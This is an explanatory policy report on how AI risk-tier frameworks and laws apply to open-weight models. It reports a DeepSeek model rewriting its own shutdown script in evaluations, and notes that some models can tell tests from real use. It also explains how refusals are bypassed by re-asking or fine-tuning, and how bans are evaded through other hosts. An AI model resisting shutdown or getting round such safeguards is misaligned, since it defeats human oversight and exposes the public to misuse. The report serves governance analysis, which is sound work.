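# What intermediate risk tiers can require of AI models whose weights are public

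## What are risk tiers, and what changes when model weights are public?

AI safety frameworks are documents in which developers, research institutes or governments set out which risks from advanced AI models they will accept and how they will deal with the rest. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025. Many frameworks sort models into risk tiers. Developers can release models in the lowest tier routinely, may release those in an intermediate tier only with extra safeguards, and must not release those in the highest tier.

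Most of those safeguards depend on people using the model through a service that the developer runs. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model without such a service. There is no settled answer to what an intermediate tier can sensibly require of these models, and the question has become more pressing as the best of them have come closer in capability to the best private models.

### Weights, fine-tuning and two kinds of safeguard

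A language model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. During training, when the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make that mistake less likely. The long first stage, pre-training, covers billions or trillions of examples and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The result is a set of files containing the weights, and anyone with those files and powerful enough hardware can run the model.

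Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that starts from those finished weights and adjusts them with a smaller, chosen set of examples. For instance, a developer might train a general model further on radiological images. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples that a stronger model had produced.

Developers also use fine-tuning for safety, training models to refuse requests for help with, say, a cyberattack. This refusal behavior is a weight-level safeguard. Because it is stored in the weights with everything else the model has learned, it is included when the weights are shared, and more fine-tuning can remove it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) cites research showing that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, and that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless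 datasets can weaken it by accident.

A deployment control, by contrast, runs on the service around the model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and software that processes content. A filter that reads each request and blocks the dangerous ones is part of the system, and someone who downloads the weights gets only the model. The developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, which may help honest users avoid accidents. But Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone running the model can leave the filter switched off.

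That leaves only the safeguard in the weights, which can be weak. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. For this analysis, it gave hacking tasks to DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The model occasionally refused, mainly when asked to work out how a piece of software operates from its compiled code. The testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times, without needing to change the weights.

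### Green, yellow and red

One widely cited tier scheme has three zones, coloured like a traffic light. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, developed it with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and they published a second version in July 2026. Its red lines mark unacceptable outcomes, such as a model that gives decisive help to a biological attack. Its yellow lines are early-warning signs, and a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards. Concordia AI then worked with Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, on the open-weight adaptation by Tse and colleagues, which keeps the three zones but changes the consequences of being in each.

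| Zone | General scheme | Adaptation for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Release with standard measures | Publish the weights in full, provided the risk stays acceptable even for copies that others have modified maliciously |
| Yellow | Release only with enhanced safeguards and authorisation | Restrict or stage the release: vetted researchers, approved uses, or a hosted service while the developer evaluates publication |
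| Red | Restrict deployment, and if necessary development | Suspend release; if the weights are already public, turn to responses by the wider ecosystem |

Most of the options in the yellow row are ways to delay publishing the weights. The adaptation also calls for safety work during training and help from the sites that host models, but the row gives no test for when a yellow-zone model may move to unrestricted download, the last step and the source of most of the difficulty with intermediate tiers.

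In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the zones to models that are now well over a year old. Most landed in the yellow zone for their ability to persuade people, though none crossed a red line. Several models trained to reason step by step were yellow for self-replication or strategic deception. The laboratory could not rule out yellow for most of the leading models on biological and chemical risks.

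### What custody allows

Custody means that only the developer holds the weights. Everyone else uses the model through the developer's servers, so the developer can decide who gets an account, watch for misuse, fix a safeguard that proves weak, and withdraw the model.

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, a site that distributes model weights. OpenAI cannot roll that model back. It could stop distributing the files, which would make the model harder to find, but existing copies would still work and their owners could pass them on.

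Publishing a model's weights ends the developer's control over all copies at once, because each copy is complete and works without the developer. The developer also can't publish to some people and not others. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who run models as they find them, from skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced groups that could retrain a model thoroughly, and note that a single release reaches all of them. The largest models need a lot of computing power to run and fine-tune, so most individuals can't tamper with them directly. But one capable team can remove the safeguards and upload the modified version, called a derivative, which others can then use without knowing how to remove the safeguards themselves.

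Models can be misused even when the developer keeps custody of the weights. People talk hosted models into misbehaving, and some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, which customers have used to override safety training without ever holding the weights. But a developer with custody can fix the problem for everyone the same day. Once the weights are public, the developer can only publish a better version and hope that people switch, which does little to stop those who prefer the old one. A developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper arguing for separate treatment of the most advanced open-weight models, describes as "no undo button".

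### Before publication and after it

Two situations call for different rules, and discussions of open-weight risk often run them together.

In one case, a developer has a model in an intermediate tier and plans to publish it, but still controls the weights. The developer can test for longer, retrain the model, offer it as a hosted service for a while, or decide not to publish. Z.ai took a similar approach with GLM-5.3 in 2026, letting vetted security partners evaluate the model before it widened access and eventually published the weights. Any of a framework's requirements can still take effect at this stage, because the developer can withhold the weights.

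In the other case, the weights are already public when somebody concludes that the model belongs in a higher tier. The tier can change for several reasons even though the weights have not. Users may find a method of fine-tuning, or attach tools, that brings out abilities the developer's tests missed. The tests may also have been wrong from the start. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Conditions outside the model can change too. Under Tse and colleagues' approach, the threshold depends partly on how well a society can absorb the harm, through its cybersecurity or its screening of DNA orders, so the same model may be tolerable at one time or place and intolerable at another.

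An instruction to suspend release has an effect before a model's weights are published, but afterward it does almost nothing about existing copies. Any remaining response has to come largely from others: model hubs, companies that run the model for customers, and the people who defend likely targets.

### Why publish weights at all

Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, but it also has benefits that closed models cannot provide. Deciding what to require of open-weight models is hard because some of these benefits come from the developer's loss of control.

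Public weights most clearly benefit research. Scientists who study how a model represents information internally need its parameters, and a hosted service usually provides only the model's answers. The release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 let independent safety researchers work on a model near the frontier, and AISI has a team whose work depends on access to weights. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims with the tools a real attacker would use, which is a harder test than prompting a hosted service.

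Public weights also let a hospital or a bank run the model on its own machines without sending patient or client data to the provider. People with poor internet connections can use it offline, and others can adapt it to a language or profession that large companies neglect. The irreversibility of release also benefits users, because the provider cannot alter or retire the copies they rely on.

Open weights also help competition. They let smaller firms and poorer countries build on expensive work, and they tend to lower prices, for attackers as well as other users. At advertised prices, one long run in AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

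The most disputed argument for public weights is that they help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly. Both could be right about different defenders. A company with many machine-learning engineers benefits considerably from a downloadable model on the day of an attack, while a hospital with two IT staff probably benefits very little.

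Tse and colleagues accept that the benefits of openness may outweigh its marginal risk, which is the danger a release adds to that of existing models and tools. They limit their framework to models at or near the frontier in dangerous fields. The great majority of open-weight models are far from that frontier and don't need an intermediate tier.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The few open-weight models that come near the frontier are only months behind it. AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber capability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two ends of the range come from different tests. On 70 separate hacking tasks, from novice to expert level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it got only as far as Opus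 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. One of these attacks has 32 steps across a corporate network and would take a human expert around 20 hours. AISI gives the longer attacks less weight because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underrated them.

Later figures do not show the gap closing further. The research organisation Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October, when Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on a cybersecurity index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading closed models scored 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. The gap looks smaller in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that when the Chinese company Moonshot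 AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, the model was 64 days behind the best publicly available closed model. The indexes differ, so the two lags cannot be directly compared, and a short lag in general ability is poor evidence of an equally short lag in hacking.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, observes that most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, including the GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen families, and that they are spreading in other countries. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about three months behind the best Chinese one. Open models are heavily used. By August 2026, Fireworks, an inference host (a company that runs models on its own hardware and sells access), was processing more than 40 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues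 (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, estimate that this was twice the volume of OpenAI's own developer service at the end of March. An intermediate tier that only American companies followed would therefore miss most of the models it was meant for.

AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. The network, Zero Energy, has stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test. The public does not get closed models in that condition, but anyone who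 downloads a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards. GPT-6 Astra was already on Epoch's index in October, so if open-weight developers stayed six or seven months behind, a downloadable model of similar skill would arrive by about May 2027. They may not keep up. AISI cautioned in July that the past lag did not predict whether they would match the large jumps closed models had made since April. By October, though, GLM-5.3 was within two points on Epoch's index of one of the models that had made those jumps.

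## Which intermediate-tier requirements depend on the developer keeping the weights?

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, a general traffic-light scheme that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2026, gives a developer three main tools for a yellow-zone model: checking users' identities, restricting the inputs and outputs of its hosted service, and overseeing where and how customers deploy the model. Tse and colleagues point out that all three rely on the developer controlling the interface between the model and its users, which it gives up by publishing the weights. After that, the developer can use these tools only on people who still choose its own service.

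The requirements in any framework can be sorted by who operates them after publication. Filtering the training data needs no operator, because the developer finished it before anyone downloaded the model. Other controls can pass to somebody else, such as a model hub that asks for identification before a download or an inference host that filters requests. Both would have to agree to do this, and neither can restrict a person who already has the files and enough hardware to run the model.

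METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists capability thresholds, security for the weights, deployment mitigations and conditions for halting deployment among the common elements of company safety policies. A later edition, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covers twelve companies. The thresholds can apply to any model, and the halting conditions apply until the weights are published. Weight security keeps unauthorised people from getting the weights, so it has no purpose once anyone can download them. Among deployment mitigations, restrictions on access depend on the developer keeping the weights, while changes to the model itself are released with them.

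### What the companies require at their middle levels

OpenAI's main policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, has had two levels, High and Critical, since its April 2025 revision. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* notes that the revision dropped the Low and Medium levels. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model rated High for either biological and chemical capability or cyber capability needs security controls, and also needs safeguards against misuse if OpenAI offers it to outsiders. At the time, OpenAI had not specified what a Critical rating would require.

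In September 2026, OpenAI gave its first Critical rating to Astra for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and released the model, so even Critical now works as an intermediate tier for a company that keeps the weights.

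These safeguards cost money to run. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI can choose to pay for this on its own servers, but someone running a downloaded model would save money by leaving such monitoring out, even if they didn't intend to misuse the model.

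OpenAI also wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) to meet Californian and European legal requirements. The middle of its three tiers covers models that might automate whole cyberattacks against reasonably well-defended targets, or give novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI adapts its mitigations to the model's "release and distribution strategy" and will not deploy a model whose residual risk is too high. The framework has no separate list of mitigations for open weights.

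That omission matters most for harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference. OpenAI thinks monitoring after deployment may address this risk better than testing beforehand, but it cannot monitor downloaded copies of its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's November overview of safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, again relies on blocking and monitoring to prevent misuse by outside users.

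OpenAI must record why it considers a model's risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. This requirement suits open weights because a developer can meet it before publishing them. A developer that publishes its weights has more reason to do so than one that keeps them, because it will have few remedies if one of those conditions arises.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks, below its existing Critical Capability Levels for severe risks. A model reaches the tracked level for weapons of mass destruction if its help to people with low to medium resources creates a material risk of attacks causing significant harm. At either level, Google must judge the residual risk acceptable before it releases the model to outsiders. At the critical level, Google also needs a safety case, a structured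 argument that the risk is acceptable.

Google's examples of safeguards against misuse are safety training, monitoring, account moderation, user verification, bug bounties, and detecting and patching jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). If Google published a model's weights, only the safety training would come with them. Google could still pay outsiders to find flaws in the model, but it could fix them only in its own service and in later versions.

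Google is more explicit than OpenAI about open weights. It acknowledges that releasing weights may let people remove any safeguard, and it recommends protecting models at the critical levels against theft. But it accepts less protection if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". This exception covers only the security requirement, and the remaining risk of misuse must still be acceptable. The framework gives no method for weighing the benefits against the risks.

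Google may also take other companies' models into account. If a comparable public model has weaker safeguards, Google can conclude that its own release adds little risk. This is reasonable for a single release, since an attacker could use the other model instead. But if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful release at each capability level would set the standard for the rest.

Meta goes furthest in adapting its tests to open weights. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, rates a model High if deploying it could substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario. Under the previous version, Meta would not release such a model. The current version allows deployment if mitigations reduce the risk to that of a Moderate model. Meta also relaxed the Critical level from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

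Whether the mitigations are good enough depends on how Meta plans to release the model. For a closed service, Meta considers attackers who can only send prompts. For an open-weight release, it also considers attackers who can retrain the model, and it does some of that retraining itself to estimate the upper limit of the model's dangerous capabilities. When Meta retests a model for cyber risk, it counts rate limits, identity controls, abuse monitoring and logging only if they would be available in the planned form of release. The mitigations for a High model could therefore be sufficient for a hosted service but not for an open-weight release.

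In Meta's example for biological weapons, one criterion is that a model respond safely to at least 80% of the requests in a refusal test called BioTIER, and to at least 40% when testers use typical attacks. A model could meet both thresholds at release and fall far short after fine-tuning. If Meta judges open releases by its own standard, which assumes an attacker who can retrain the model, the old ban on releasing High models would still largely apply to open weights, at least until refusals can withstand retraining. But Meta has some discretion, because it doesn't specify which attacks count as typical.

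Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models. METR's comparison uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, which has since been revised. That version required a model at AI Safety Level 3 to have safeguards that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse and security good enough to stop most attackers from stealing the weights. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot meet the security requirement for that model.

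All of these companies allow the release of a more dangerous model if they can add stronger controls, and OpenAI and Meta have recently extended that approach to risk levels that once called for stopping or had no defined response. That may be sensible for models on the companies' own servers, but it makes the rating a poor guide to whether the weights are safe to publish, because so much of the protection is outside the model.

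### The controls one by one

The table below covers the controls that recur in these frameworks. "Operator" means whoever can make the control work after the weights are public.

| Control | Operator after publication | Does it work on a downloaded copy? | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | The developer, for its own accounts | No | Checks by model hubs before download and by inference hosts |
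| Input and output filters | Whoever runs the model | Only if that person leaves them on | A filter published with the weights; filters run by hosts |
| Rate limits | Whoever runs the model | No; hardware is the only limit | Limits set by hosts |
| Usage monitoring | The developer, on its own service | No | Hosts' logs; checks on publicly posted derivatives |
| Account bans | The developer, on its own service | No | Bans by hosts and hubs |
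| Patching | The developer issues the fix; each user decides whether to install it | Only if the user installs it | A corrected version, with notices to hosts and known users |
| Withdrawal | The developer and the hubs, for the files they distribute | No; existing copies still run | Agreements with hubs and hosts to stop offering the model |
| Weight security | Nobody | No | Security before publication; keeping stronger versions private |
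| Incident reporting | The developer, hosts and users | Yes, if someone notices and reports the incident | A public reporting channel |
| Documentation | The developer, which can update it | Yes, though a derivative may appear without it | None needed |
| Training-data filtering | Nobody; the work is complete | Yes, though a user can supply the missing information | None needed |
| Refusal training | Nobody; it is part of the weights | Yes, until someone removes it | Training that is harder to undo |

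Rate limits get less attention than filters but can matter as much for some kinds of harm. A scam operation, for example, depends more on producing many messages than on the quality of any one. The developer of a hosted model can slow the operation down without knowing what the messages are for, but if the operation downloads the model, it can produce as many as its hardware allows.

Patching is unreliable because users may have good reasons not to install a fix. A company that has thoroughly tested its product on one version of a model may not want to switch to another. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications share a few open models, an uncorrected flaw can cause related failures across all of those applications.

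Weight security still matters before publication. If the weights were stolen during a staged release, the developer would lose control over whether to publish them, perhaps halfway through testing. Developers also often hold versions that are more dangerous than the one they plan to publish, such as a model before refusal training or one deliberately trained in a dangerous field for testing. Those versions still need protection after the safer one is published.

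The last two rows of the table are the most useful for a downloaded model, because their protection is in the weights. Tse and colleagues call data filtering one of the most durable defences, since nobody can reactivate a capability that the model never learned. Refusal training is easier to remove. An intermediate tier can include either, but the developer has to do the work before it knows how people will misuse the model.

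### The developer's own hosted version

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still offer the model through accounts on its own service, with filters, monitoring and bans. Many people will use that service because it is convenient, and its controls still prevent accidents and stop some casual misuse. If the model is very large, the controls also cover customers who lack the hardware to run a copy themselves, unless they find another host.

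When only the developer holds the weights, banning a user from its service ends their access to the model. Once the weights are public, a determined user can spend some time and perhaps money to get around a ban, either by using the same model through an inference host with looser rules or by renting hardware and running it privately.

Tse and colleagues suggest that developers also study abuse on comparable hosted systems to infer how people may be misusing downloaded copies. This could reveal a new kind of scam or a common way around refusals, but it probably gives a poor estimate of how much misuse there is. People who expect the developer to catch them have the most reason to use a private copy.

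Hosted controls are more useful when the developer keeps part of the model private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that Meta planned eventually to offer open versions of its new models while keeping some pieces proprietary. Losing access to the hosted service matters little unless those private pieces make the hosted model much better at a dangerous task than the public version.

A developer should therefore assess hosted and downloadable releases separately. Strong monitoring may bring the risk of the hosted version down to an acceptable level, but it does not reduce the risk of the downloaded version. Meta's framework comes close to this approach. Its cyber rating applies to a particular form of release, and Meta updates a model's safety report when the model moves from closed deployment to open release.

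### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act exempts developers from some documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must evaluate and adversarially test them, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity, whether the weights are open or closed.

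Developers who release their weights can still do the required testing, because most of it happens before release. Incident tracking is harder for them, because a closed developer can search its own logs, while an open-weight developer depends on users, hosts, researchers or the press to report what has happened. An open-weight developer can comply by investigating and passing on what it learns, but it may learn very little. The cybersecurity duty depends most clearly on the developer keeping the weights.

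The Code of Practice covers that duty in more detail. It is a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can use to show they comply with the Act. METR (2025) published a template for company frameworks, based mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter. The template separates safety mitigations, which reduce the danger from using a model, from security mitigations, which protect the model itself. The Code treats the two very differently, which matters for open weights.

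Developers that sign the Code promise to protect their models against theft and unauthorised release until they publish the weights or securely delete them. The Code also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

As downloadable models improve, the exemption covers more closed models, because those less capable than the best downloadable model no longer need protection under the Code. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber capability, so a closed model could become exempt within a year of its release. Its developer would then have no obligation under the Code to keep it private. Google has a similar provision that allows it to lower its recommended security if other public models with weaker protection have much the same capabilities.

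The Code's safety mitigations do not end at publication in the same way. Signatories must choose safeguards robust enough against attacks, including fine-tuning, given how they distribute the model. The options include filtering training data, teaching the model to refuse, and holding the weights back at first, all of which an open-weight developer can do. It can also offer filters and monitoring, but it can't honestly count them as protection for copies that run without them.

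Since the Code is voluntary, an open-weight developer can also decline to sign it, as Meta did in July 2025. The AI Act's duties still apply, and the developer has to show that it meets them in some other way.

### What US state laws require

California's SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) summarises it as requiring frontier developers to share how they govern their models and reduce risks. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. It has no exemption for open weights, and its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy.

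Under SB 53, a large developer's published framework must cover the security of unreleased weights, so the law doesn't require secrecy after publication. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. These incidents include certain injuries and deaths after someone steals or tampers with weights. That category has little relevance to a model that anyone may download, but developers must still report catastrophic harm from an open-weight model. OpenAI, which uses its governance framework to comply with SB 53, counts as severe harm a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

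Under SB 53, requirements that depend on the developer keeping the weights come mainly from the developer's own promises, because the law penalises a large developer for failing to follow its published framework. A company that promises to monitor all use of its High models can't keep that promise once it publishes the weights of one. An open-weight developer would do better to promise specific tests before release and a named contact for incident reports.

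From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The revenue threshold is the same for open and closed releases. Developers can publish a framework without keeping the weights, but the 72-hour deadline helps only after they learn of an incident, which for a downloaded model could be weeks after it happened.

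Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. It too applies based on the developer's size. An auditor can examine an open-weight developer's tests, training records and reasons for publishing. For a hosted model, the auditor could also check the company's records to see whether its monitoring worked, but there are no equivalent records for copies on other people's machines.

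The revenue thresholds may exclude some of the developers that matter most for open weights. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, has annual revenue far above $500 million, but a start-up could publish a similarly capable model while earning much less. The compute thresholds leave a similar gap, since a developer that trains efficiently can get close to the frontier with fewer operations. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the compute threshold.

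These laws mostly regulate the developer. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) proposes that governments also require inference hosts and companies that deploy models to secure the systems they control. These companies can still operate some of the controls that a developer gives up by releasing the weights.

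## How is an open-weight model assigned to an intermediate tier?

Revenue and computing power thresholds decide which developers a law covers, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular model is dangerous, so someone has to assess the model itself. Concordia AI and Z.ai published a framework for assessing open-weight models in November 2026, and DeepSeek announced a policy for its own models on 3 December. Concordia AI and Z.ai start from the harm a release could cause in the world as it is, while DeepSeek starts by comparing the new model with models that people can already use. The same model could therefore be in the middle tier of one scheme and outside it in the other.

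### Four dimensions of risk

To set a safety margin for open weights, Tse and colleagues weigh four dimensions together: deployment environment, threat source, enabling capability and societal resilience.

Deployment environment means the setting in which people run the model, including the industry, the law, the kind of user and any supervision. The developer of a hosted service largely designs that setting, but the setting of a downloaded model varies from user to user. It could be a bank with a compliance department or a private project that nobody supervises.

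A threat source is anything that could trigger the harm, including malicious users, operators' mistakes and faults in the model. Fine-tuning by outsiders adds to these sources because it can produce behaviour that the developer never saw.

Enabling capability means the abilities that make a particular harm possible. The most important are bottlenecks, which determine whether an attack can work. For example, someone planning a cyberattack may already have a list of known software flaws and lack only the skill to exploit one. A model that supplies that skill is more dangerous than one that adds flaws to the list.

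Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it. Open weights can raise it, since defenders can adapt a downloaded model to their own systems. Tse and colleagues think this lowers the overall risk only if defences spread faster than attackers gain access to better models.

Environment, threat source and capability together determine a society's exposure, and a model crosses a threshold when that exposure exceeds the society's resilience. Neither exposure nor resilience has a unit of measurement, and the framework recommends one overall judgement instead of a separate test for each dimension. Two careful assessors could therefore put the same model in different zones without either making an obvious mistake. That is a serious weakness in a rule that companies apply to themselves, often with a financial stake in the result. Fixed scores would be easier to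 check, though they would need constant revision as models became too capable for the tests.

Another difficulty is that the framework does not specify whose resilience counts. Resilience varies between countries, but published weights are available in all of them. A developer could reasonably use the resilience of the weakest society in which the harm is likely to start. This matters most for biological risks, because an outbreak can begin where screening of DNA orders is poor and then spread to countries where it is good.

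### Why the threshold is lower for open weights

The framework's central claim is that an open-weight model should cross a threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted model. Publishing the weights removes the hosted service's controls and gives access to people the service would have excluded, so the same capability leads to more harm.

Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a hosted model for a certain attack, the service stops 90% of them, and 1% of the rest succeed with the model's help. That gives one successful attack a year. If the developer publishes the weights and the same 1,000 people try without being stopped, ten succeed. For the number to fall back to one, the model would have to help so little that only one person in 1,000 succeeded.

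The size of the adjustment depends on how well the hosted safeguards work. If they stopped only 20% of attempts, publishing the weights would make little difference to the number of attacks, at least until more people made attempts. Tse and colleagues concede that the contrast is less clear in practice, because people also misuse closed models. They also suggest that thresholds for open models might rise over time as the community finds and fixes problems.

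The framework lowers the threshold for a model's capability as released, with its refusals intact. Under it, developers should also judge enabling capability by what a well-resourced group could draw out through fine-tuning. Making both adjustments in full would count the loss of the refusals twice, because fine-tuning can remove them. Once a developer has measured the model without refusals, the remaining reasons for a lower threshold are that more people can use the model and nobody is monitoring them.

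### What the yellow zone permits

The yellow zone permits only restricted or staged release while the developer evaluates publication. The green zone's standard comes closest to a test for publication in the framework, and maliciously modified copies of the model must also meet it. More refusal training therefore helps only if it survives modification. This leaves few ways to move a model from yellow to green: the developer could remove the dangerous ability, wait until society is better defended, or find through further testing that its first risk estimate was too high.

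Further testing may not settle the matter. Tse and colleagues warn that estimates of residual risk are more uncertain for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because nobody can be sure how long the safeguards will last, and they want developers to report that uncertainty. If the plausible range of risk runs from acceptable to unacceptable, the developer of a hosted model can launch cautiously and watch what happens. A developer that publishes weights cannot withdraw them if its estimate proves too optimistic, so a wide range should count against publication.

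### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek's scheme leaves less room for judgement at the start. The company compares each candidate with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the leading closed models that people reach through a controlled service. It makes these comparisons separately in each area of risk and ignores the model's overall ranking, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

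| Tier | The model's position in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Red-line analysis, with extra mitigation, testing and approval |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin; otherwise no publication |

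The four areas are cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. DeepSeek includes self-replication, deception and power-seeking in this area, according to 赵 (2026) in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks that open weights make worse, because they found no substantial evidence that publication increases it. Under DeepSeek's more cautious approach, a model that is unremarkable at hacking and biology could still be L3 because it can copy itself.

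DeepSeek approves hosted services and published weights separately, so it can offer a model through its website while keeping the weights private. A Concordia AI evaluation cited in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) illustrates why. A DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the service's guardrails and 12% of the time with them.

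### The conditions for L2

The fullest account of the middle tier comes from 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, an article for the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi. Before publishing the weights of an L2 model, DeepSeek must:

- carry out a red-line analysis;
- apply its mitigation measures strictly, giving priority to those that still work after release;
- test the model without guardrails;
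- consider releasing it in stages;
- obtain explicit approval from the company's AI ethics committee.

DeepSeek's red-line analysis follows the general traffic-light scheme. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) lists its three dimensions as deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. The analysis omits societal resilience, which Concordia AI and Z.ai added for open weights. DeepSeek does weigh the benefits of open weights to defenders, but the analysis does not separately assess how prepared those defenders are.

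Testing without guardrails does little to distinguish L2, because DeepSeek runs these tests on every model whose weights it plans to publish, including L1 models, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026). Staged release also adds less to L2 than it could, because the company only has to consider it.

The priority for lasting measures is the condition best suited to open weights, because it directs effort towards training data and the model's own behaviour rather than filters that a downloader will never run. But DeepSeek has set no minimum for how much modification a safeguard must withstand, so a developer could meet the condition by choosing the most durable measure available, even if it was weak.

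That makes the committee's decision especially important. The committee has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management and from its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when necessary, but Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* does not mention a requirement to do so. DeepSeek also keeps the teams that evaluate models independent of those that manage releases, which should make it harder for a release manager to pressure an evaluator. But these teams all work for the same company, and product staff can sit on the committee that approves the release.

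### The safety margin for L3

At L3, DeepSeek reverses the presumption. It must not publish the weights unless the red-line analysis shows a safety margin between the residual risk and the red line, and it has recorded that margin internally. DeepSeek will not release a model at any level if it judges the residual risk unacceptable, but the L2 conditions do not require a documented margin.

DeepSeek has not said how large the margin is. It relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and has not committed to publishing its full analyses, according to ChinaTechNews. 程 says that measuring the margin is one of the policy's real tests. The distance between a language model and a red line, such as decisive help with a biological attack, has no unit comparable to the ratio of a bridge's capacity to its expected load, which one engineer can calculate and another can check.

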